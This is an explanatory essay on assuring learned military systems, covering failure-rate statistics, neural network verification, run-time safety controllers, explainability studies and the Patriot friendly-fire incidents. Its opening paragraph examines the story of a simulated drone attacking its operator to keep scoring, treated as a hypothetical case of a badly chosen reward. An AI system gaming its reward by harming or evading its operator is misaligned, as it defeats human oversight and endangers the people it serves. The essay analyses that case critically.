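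People still sometimes repeat the story as a test result. It describes a possible case of a badly chosen reward, like the boat that circled in a lagoon, but the outcome depends on details the story leaves out. Killing the operator would raise the drone's score only if the drone could go on earning points without permission. If the simulator gave no points for unapproved attacks, the drone would need both the operator and the tower to score, so the best policy would leave them unharmed.

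## What tests, proofs and safety limits can establish before use

Engineers can gather evidence about a network before anyone relies on it, even if they cannot interpret how it works. They can run it many times and count the failures. For some networks, they can prove mathematically that a certain mistake never happens. They can also leave the network unchanged and add a simpler controller that intervenes near a safety limit. The value of these methods depends on how well people can describe in advance the conditions the weapon will meet and the mistakes it must not make.

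### Counting failures

Suppose the depot's sentry sorts 300 crossings in a row without a mistake. Its failure rate need not be zero, since a sentry that fails once in 500 crossings would get through 300 without a mistake more often than not. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask which value of p would give such a clean run only a 5% chance:

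(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure let testers say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials, which would take more than eight years at ten flights a day. The 95% means that a sentry with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the 300-trial test at most about 5% of the time. It is not the chance that a sentry that passed is good, which also depends on what share of the sentries tested are bad.

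If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and testers need about 475 trials to support the same 1% claim. If the engineers retrain the network to fix the fault, they have a new network, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. If 270 of the 300 crossings took place in clear weather and 30 in fog, the clean run can only put the failure rate in fog below about 10%. If none took place in snow, it gives no figure for snow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Defense Department's AI office, warns that testers may not be able to collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use.

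In war, an opponent chooses some of the conditions. Suppose one unusual condition always makes the sentry fail but arises by chance in only one crossing in 10,000. A test of 300 crossings would miss it 97% of the time, and the low failure rate that testers reported would be correct for ordinary traffic. But an opponent who discovered the condition could produce it every time. The Go program KataGo had this kind of weakness, which almost never mattered until researchers trained an opponent to look for it. Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, but it does not help with this problem unless someone searches the simulator for the worst cases.

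### Proving something about a network

A test checks one input at a time, while a proof can cover infinitely many. An engineer states a range of inputs and a requirement for the output. A program called a verifier then either finds a counterexample, which is an input in that range that breaks the requirement, or proves that none exists.

Take a tiny network that turns a sensor reading x into a steering command y:

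h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x between 0 and 2. Running the network at 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 1, but leaves the values in between unchecked. A verifier might begin with rough limits: h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This limit is too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together. The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 1. If x is at most 1, h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for every x in the range.

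The best current verifiers calculate limits and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits. A good verifier avoids checking most of them, because tighter limits often show that a unit is always active or always inactive throughout the range.

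No one knows a method that avoids them in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete. For problems in this class, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, here by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but there is no known way to always find a solution quickly. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Such a puzzle has a list of conditions like "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false meets them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

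1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and a network needs only one unit to calculate it. If the network adds up these results, the total equals the number of conditions only when all of them hold. A verifier that quickly answered every question about every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, though, and many practical ones are much easier.

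### Collision avoidance, a favourable case

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original software looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 units and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

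Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 2 in a million for encounters like those in the simulator. Katz and colleagues considered the simulations insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so a faulty region could lie between the simulated points.

For 42 of the networks, the verifier proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the remaining four. In one network, it found an input for which the advice disagreed with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to fix it by retraining.

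One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the requirement turned out to be wrong. The engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. Someone therefore still has to judge whether a requirement describes what people want. None of these proofs showed that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. To show that, the engineers would also have to reason about how the aircraft move after each piece of advice, as in any closed loop.

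### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Katz and colleagues' slowest completed proof for a single network took about 50 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 standard questions about the same aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition has also grown, from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 programs and 30 sets in 2026.

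The winner in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate depends on which problems people proposed, so it can't be assumed for an arbitrary network. The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs may vary and how far.

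With the aircraft networks, engineers can let five inputs vary over wide ranges because they know what each one means. With pictures, they usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one picture, allow every brightness value in it to change by a small amount, and prove that no such change alters the network's answer. A typical allowance is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital picture. The proof shows that invisible alterations of that size, like the ones that can make a network label a lion as a library, cannot change the answer for that picture. It does not cover the same truck seen from another side or standing on snow, the changes that cut the accuracy of radar recognition by more than half.

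Even narrow guarantees are hard to obtain. One set of problems used networks that researchers had trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, specifically to make such proofs possible. The table gives the results for one network design at two allowances.

| Allowed change per brightness value | Right on the original picture | Provably right under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
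| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary networks, trained only for accuracy, classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. So an engineer who wants provable robustness must still give up much accuracy, and a weapon that misclassifies more objects in normal conditions is hardly safer overall. When the organisers selected 60 questions of varying difficulty about networks like these, the best program could answer 38.

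A few problems were closer to controlling a moving machine. Two programs settled all 80 questions about the stability of a small simulated drone, although a network that approximated the drone's physics replaced the real equations. Several programs also settled all 60 questions about an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A second network generated the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represented the surroundings. The proof covers every image this second network can generate, but a real camera will record others, so the sim-to-real gap affects proofs as well as training.

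Verifiers also make errors. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another program, which had a late bug, did so 955 times. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot strictly guarantee its results because it rounds numbers to save time. Rounding differences of a millionth changed the winners of some simulated dogfights, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the aircraft's own computer.

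### A simpler controller at the limit

In run-time assurance, a separate, simpler controller monitors the aircraft and overrides or adjusts the network's commands near a safety limit, so no one needs to understand the network. F-16s have used a system of this kind that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up if it predicts a collision with the ground, whatever the pilot is doing.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's commands with safe ones and does not switch abruptly from one to the other. Engineers first write each limit as a number that must not fall below zero. For a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet, this is

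h = altitude − 18,700

An aircraft can have a positive h and still be unable to avoid crossing the limit. Suppose it is diving so steeply that it needs 900 feet to level out. At 20,000 feet, h is 1,300 and the aircraft can recover with 400 feet to spare. At 19,400 feet, h is still 700, but it is too late to recover. Guardrails therefore relies on a backup manoeuvre, which in these flights was a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times a second, a computer simulates the aircraft beginning this manoeuvre immediately, and takes the smallest value of h along the way as the real margin. It also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. The safe set is all the states from which the aircraft could complete the manoeuvre without crossing a limit.

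The margin then determines how much influence the pilot keeps:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. Suppose β is 1, the pilot wants to roll left at 30 degrees per second, and the backup would roll right at 10. With a margin of 3, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft rolls left at about 28 degrees per second. With a margin of 1, λ is 0.37 and it rolls left at about 15. With a margin of 0.1, λ is 0.90 and it rolls right at about 6. With a margin of zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command.

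Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft never leaves the safe set, whatever the pilot commands, as long as the commands do not change too sharply as the aircraft's state changes and the aircraft moves as the equations predict. The proof does not depend on how the pilot, or a network in the pilot's place, arrives at a command, which makes the method attractive for systems that nobody can interpret. But the equations treat the aircraft as a single point, leave out wind, and simplify how quickly the aircraft responds.

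### Guardrails in flight

The team tested the method on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had also flown the AI dogfights. The aircraft completed all 14 planned test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then through a floor of 18,700 feet. In another he flew straight at an invisible boundary. After Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary, he kept trying to roll across it for about 25 seconds. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary every time.

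The aircraft did briefly exceed a third limit, a maximum of 4 g (four times the force of normal gravity), by fractions of a g. The software had capped the command at 4 g, but the real aircraft overshot the command, an effect the simplified equations did not include. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced this by leaving the pilot less control but chose not to. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly because nobody had written a limit to prevent that.

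Fourteen successes alone would be weak statistical evidence, since they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The case for Guardrails rests more on the proof, and the flights show that the simplified equations were accurate enough for these manoeuvres.

The flights do not show how a learned policy would behave under the same supervision. If the policy had trained without Guardrails, the aircraft would respond differently near a limit than it did in training, which is a form of distribution shift. A policy trained with Guardrails might learn to fly hard against the limits, because doing so never had bad consequences in training. In both cases, the proof implies that the aircraft should stay inside the safe set, but it might fly badly or fail in its task.

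### Why "lawful target" has no such limit

The method works for altitude because the aircraft can measure it, a few equations predict how it will change, and a known manoeuvre preserves it. Whether a vehicle is a lawful target fails the first of these conditions, because no sensor can measure lawfulness. An engineer might use the recognition network's score for "tank" instead, but the safety controller would then depend on the network it is supposed to check. That network could be overconfident, as the Air Force's recognition program was.

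Lawfulness also depends on facts that may not appear in any picture, such as whether the crew is surrendering or how many civilians are in the building behind. States have a legal duty to consider such questions when they review a new weapon, but no one has a formula for answering them from sensor data. Holding fire is often a safe backup, but there is no margin for determining when the weapon should do so.

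Proofs face the same obstacle. The rule "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead" can be stated mathematically because it refers to quantities that the network receives as inputs. But to prove that a network never labels an ambulance as a military truck, an engineer would first need a mathematical description of every possible picture of an ambulance. The engineer could then use that description to recognise ambulances and would have little need for the network.

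Engineers can set limits that stand in for lawfulness, such as a geographical boundary, a time limit or a maximum number of attacks. The ICRC recommends limits of this kind, and a controller like Guardrails could enforce some of them quite strictly. They reduce the harm that a wrong identification can do, because the weapon can reach fewer people, but they do not make a wrong identification inside the boundary less likely.

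### When the weights keep changing

Evidence from tests and proofs applies only to the set of weights examined. If the model is frozen, the certifying authority can keep a copy of the file and check that every weapon carries the same one. The certificate can still go out of date if sensors wear or the surroundings change, so it should state the conditions it covers.

With continual learning, the test results stop applying at the first update, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded, even if it is better on average. Any proof based on the old weights must also be redone. If the weapon updates itself every night, testers would need to repeat the whole programme every day. Run-time assurance is least affected by updates, since its proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network, but it can enforce only the limits that people can write down.

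An opponent can also influence what such a weapon learns. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, points out in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire) that camouflage and deception could distort the data it learns from. She proposes limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them when their behaviour changes. Her article is an argument and reports no tests. For systems that change after deployment, Kapusta and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring, periodic re-testing and strict control over which version is in use.

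Monitoring a weapon in use can be a slow way to detect a rise in its failure rate. If an update raises the rate from 1% to 5%, people need about 60 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if they recognise every failure that occurs. One failure would not show that the rate had changed. Some weapons might never reach 60 uses, and after a strike it is often unclear whether the weapon identified its target correctly.

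A more practical arrangement is to collect data in the field, retrain the network elsewhere, test the result and release it as a new frozen version. The weapon then adapts every few weeks or months, and each version has its own test evidence. The 2023 edition of the US directive on autonomous weapons is consistent with this approach, since it requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. This approach loses the fast adaptation that makes continual learning attractive in war, so armed forces will probably feel some pressure to shorten the testing.

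### How the Pentagon proposes to test learned systems

Kapusta and colleagues explain how the Defense Department's AI office thinks its programmes should handle these problems. They start from the premise that no system is free of risk and that testers cannot try every condition, so a programme should begin with an explicit claim that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. It then builds an "assurance case", a structured argument that links this claim to test results, records of the training data, security checks and other evidence. A plan sets out how the programme will keep the argument valid for as long as the system is in service.

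For the depot's sentry, the claim might be that it misses fewer than 1% of people who cross the fence in daylight without snow. The 300 trials without a miss would support that figure if they all took place in those conditions. A rule that switches the sentry to human control when it snows would enforce the snow condition. Readers could then see that the argument contains no evidence about people who try to deceive the sentry.

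Kapusta and colleagues are particularly worried about such gaps between specialist teams. In their example, security testers check the software for familiar weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Each report looks acceptable by itself, but neither team asks whether someone could cause a dangerous movement by altering what the robot sees.

The framework is a proposal, and it leaves the choice of methods to developers. It does not specify how many trials are enough or how large a risk is acceptable, so two programmes could follow it and demand very different evidence. It is also intended to get AI into service faster. According to the proposal, this is compatible with rigour because developers would know from the start what they have to show. That may well be true of paperwork, but it is less plausible for trials, because the number needed depends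 on the failure rate that someone wants to rule out.

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons of all kinds, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work was redundant. The armed services run most trials themselves, so the cut need not reduce the number of trials, but it leaves fewer independent specialists to judge whether they resemble the conditions of use.

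## Studies of whether people can explain and foresee learned behaviour

A tester can count a network's failures without understanding them, but a guard who works beside the depot's sentry has to judge whether tonight's report is one of those failures. DARPA ran a programme from 2017 to 2021 to help people in her position. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed at systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. By that standard, an explanation fails if it leads the guard to trust a false report, however clear it seemed to her. Gunning's 2017 progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists people's ability to predict what a system will do among the measures of a good explanation.

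### What an explanation can look like

Many programs draw a heat map of what mattered in a picture by calculating the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Others alter a whole object and record how the score changes.

A simpler model can imitate the network in a form that people can read. Turek calls this "model induction" in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides. For the sentry, an engineer could run 10,000 pictures through the network and fit a few written rules to its answers. If the rules agree with the network on 97% of the pictures, the guard gets a readable summary that is wrong about the network's answers to the other 300, which probably include the odd cases she most needs to foresee.

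With reinforcement learning, engineers can display the rewards that the machine expects. A network normally gives one value, Q(s, a), for each action. If engineers train a separate network for each type of reward, the total splits into parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The patrol vehicle might score a left turn at 6 (9 for expected crossings, minus 3 for fuel) and a right turn at 5 (5.5 minus 0.5). A viewer can see that the vehicle turns left because of the higher score for expected crossings, and that it would turn right if the fuel penalties were 50% larger.

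A counterfactual describes what the machine would have done if something had been different, such as "without the gravel, it would have reported an animal". Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe two difficulties with counterfactuals from their work in DARPA's programme. People want to hear about things like a pedestrian's clothing, but the network receives pixels, and changing pixels can give misleading answers about clothing. Many changes would also alter the decision, so a program that explains it has to choose which to mention. For example, if flowers die because nobody watered them, the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but only the gardener's failure sounds like an explanation. Druce and colleagues knew of no general way to automate that choice.

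### Whether a heat map depends on the network

An explanation can look sensible but have almost nothing to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heat maps. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its answers should change greatly. The maps from the plain gradient and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, another popular method, gave nearly the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in any picture without using a network.

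Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which can mislead an analyst. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1. A trained network with gradients of 3, −2, 4 and 1 gives a map of 0, 0, 4 and 1. A random network with gradients of −1, 5, −2 and 3 gives 0, 0, −2 and 3. In both maps the dark pixels are blank and the bright ones are coloured, so the analyst sees the shape of the object either way. The same would happen with a thermal image of a warm truck on cold ground.

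Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. When one of them was given a handwritten zero, several methods still produced maps that closely traced the digit's shape. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks.

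Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer type of image network, and the maps changed greatly, which is the result needed to pass. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but only experiments with people can show whether they draw the right conclusions from the map.

### Predicting an agent's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a learned agent's choices. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched the agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack one of four quadrants of a map each turn. One group saw heat maps, one saw bars showing the expected rewards, one saw both, and one saw neither. Each participant predicted 14 of the agent's choices,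 and after each prediction saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its choices. The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither, but their predictions were not consistently better. No group improved over the 14 choices. On two choices where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did worse than guessing. On three other choices, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. One participant without explanations got one of these three right by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, and ran out of time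 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The reward bars did help some people find a fault. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. So an explanation may help people find what is wrong with an agent but do little to help them predict its next move.

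Having only four options also makes predictions unusually easy to score. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares these data with a game that offers 144 actions, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. An aircraft's controls vary continuously, so researchers would have to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

### What DARPA's programme found

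By July 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, often online. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. However, the slides summarise many experiments and give no overall size for any of these effects.

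Druce and colleagues first tried to explain an agent that had learned to play the video game Amidar. The agent seemed skilful, and would turn into a side street just before an enemy reached it, but their software could not produce a sensible explanation of its behaviour. When they tested it with fewer enemies, or with parts of the board already marked as visited, its scores collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and compared it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so. Each move had an exact mathematical cause, but there was no general reason that a person could have used to predict the next one.

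The team's final study used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could choose when to use a learned helper, which the researchers had altered so that it failed in about a third of the rounds. In one version, it stopped fighting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying counterfactual explanations of recorded games, players understood the helper better, made better choices about when to use it and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep working. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

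This is good evidence that an explanation can help people predict failures and work around them. But the researchers had planted failures that followed a rule simple enough to state in one sentence. Faults that arise in training may not follow such simple rules. Some players also held on to wrong ideas, saying that the helper was "scared" of big enemies or rejecting correct explanations because no human would fail in that way.

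People may need a procedure for assessing an agent as much as they need an explanation of it. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. In their version, people say what an agent should do next, see what it did, and then say why it did so and what they have learned. In one experiment, two groups looked for ten faults in the same agent, with the same explanations. The group that followed the review reported an average of 13.2 problems, against 6.3 for the other group. It also found a larger share of the real faults, and more of its reports were correct.

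### Prediction and confidence in newer studies

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. Someone who could do this reliably might have noticed the fault in the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. In an online survey, 100 people saw explanations of single moments of play and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each type of explanation received 400 answers.

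| What people saw | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Guessing would again score 25%. For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people with heat maps was wrong. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose, because only its rewards were negative. People felt they understood the stated action almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often when using it. Across all the explanations, participants were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and about 38% of those were correct. Some participants found the survey confusing, and the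 median session took only 14 minutes, so people with more practice might do better.

Other recent experiments did find that people predicted better with certain explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were at least four times as high with the study's new explanations as with none, or with either of two simpler kinds. If half the answers were right without the new explanations, fourfold odds would mean that 80% were right with them. A language model wrote these explanations, and they worked about as well as those by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also reports better predictions, for teams of agents, but it compared its explanations only with another kind,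 so the result does not show how people would have done without any.

In one study of language models, explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's own explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each phase, the rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

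The results therefore depend heavily on the explanation and the agent. People's predictions improved most clearly when a short description captured what the agent would do. Their confidence could rise whether or not their predictions improved, so developers should not rely on users' opinions to choose between explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, calls the results of user studies inconsistent, partly because researchers measure different things. It also describes work in which explanations did not improve people's performance significantly more than showing the AI's confidence score. Such a score can be misleading, as it was with the Air Force's overconfident recognition program.

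Some people notice when an explanation does not let them test their ideas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study in which one group could search for videos of particular behaviour, while another saw a fixed selection. A participant in the second group lowered their confidence and commented, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". This person wanted to look for counterexamples, which a fixed selection does not allow. In the group that could search, six of eight people adjusted their confidence in a way that fitted what they had seen.

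### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

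People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people knowing enough about AI to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate for AI advice by less than two percentage points.

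A person who changes their answer after correct advice has used it well, but the main results count that change the same way as one that follows wrong advice. The curve therefore measures willingness to follow advice more directly than it measures automation bias. A separate analysis suggests that knowledge of AI did help. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

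Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two possible answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work, but people who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice. A trained aircraft spotter would have less reason to do so. The experiment also gave participants no explanations of the advice, so it cannot show whether explanations would make them rely on it less or more.

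Direct measurements of pilots are scarcer. In 2021, DARPA described flights at the University of Iowa in which sensors recorded a pilot's bodily responses while a program appeared to fly a jet trainer. A safety pilot in the other seat was carrying out the program's commands. The announcement explained the method but gave no results. In the later X-62A dogfights, the pilots on board never had to take over, but this does not show whether they trusted the agent. A pilot may leave the controls alone because he trusts the agent, or because the test plan tells him to wait until the aircraft reaches a limit.

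### Whether weapon users need explanations

Nathan Wood, a philosopher, argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explainability matters less to weapon users than people think. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI that needs explaining, and most of the rest use fairly simple software. Where a network is opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it. Users need training to learn how to work with the machine and when it fails. Wood adds that calling a system "explainable" may do harm, because users may assume it makes fewer mistakes and watch it less carefully.

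The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) is less sceptical, and presents autonomous systems' inability to explain their actions to users as a limit on their effectiveness. The StarCraft experiment gives this view some support, since players who understood the helper's failures got more out of it. Wood's warning fits the experiments in which confidence rose but accuracy hardly did. His claim about watchfulness is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, because none of them measured how closely a weapon's crew watched the weapon.

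Much of the disagreement disappears when one asks who needs the explanation. Turek's slides distinguish developers, who use explanations to modify a system, from service members, who use them to make decisions, and from policymakers and regulators, who need to know that decisions are justified. Even a rough heat map is useful to a developer with hours to spare if it suggests that the sentry relies on gravel, because she can then test it with trucks on snow. An investigator can study a recorded decision after an accident, much as Dodge and colleagues' participants reviewed their games. A commander choosing where to send a weapon needs to know the conditions in which it fails, and probably has little use for an explanation of one past action.

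Wood accepts that developers need explanations, so the dispute is about whether they help an operator who has a few seconds to decide. Anderson and colleagues gave people eight minutes for most choices, and those with the most information still ran out of time most often. Druce and colleagues showed explanations after play because the helper was too complex to explain during it. An operator in action is likely to find a tested instruction such as "do not rely on it in snow" more useful than a heat map, though someone may have needed heat maps to discover the problem with snow.

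### From volunteers to trained crews

A military crew may train on one system for months, while most of these volunteers had two hours or less. The crew should learn more about how the system behaves, but may also learn to accept its advice out of habit, as some accounts of the Patriot crews in 2003 suggest. Laboratory studies cannot show which effect would be stronger. The volunteers also risked nothing when they were wrong. Experiments with video games leave out fear, fatigue and orders from a superior, each of which could change how a person treats a machine's advice.

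How often a system fails may matter most. Players in the StarCraft study saw the helper fail in about a third of the rounds, so they had plenty of chances to learn its weaknesses. If a weapon fails once in 500 uses, an operator who practises with it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. Trainers could introduce failures deliberately, as Druce and colleagues did, but only of kinds they have already thought of.

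## Evidence from weapons in use

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software followed written rules, so the inquiries into these incidents show how well people could foresee and explain the behaviour of a weapon that did not use machine learning. There is much less evidence about weapons that use learned recognition.

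### The Tornado

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado returned from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, reports that the software compared each object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered many different anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

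Another safeguard failed. Military aircraft carry a device called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a coded signal. The battery sent the encrypted signal, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its device had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted signal because nobody had loaded the codes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

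The British board could point to the criteria, explain why they were so broad, and say that it would have been better to base them on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Nobody can explain a deep network's mistake so directly. Even with written rules, official accounts emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shot, but it also listed the criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and flight route planning as contributing factors.

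### The Hornet

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how crews left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

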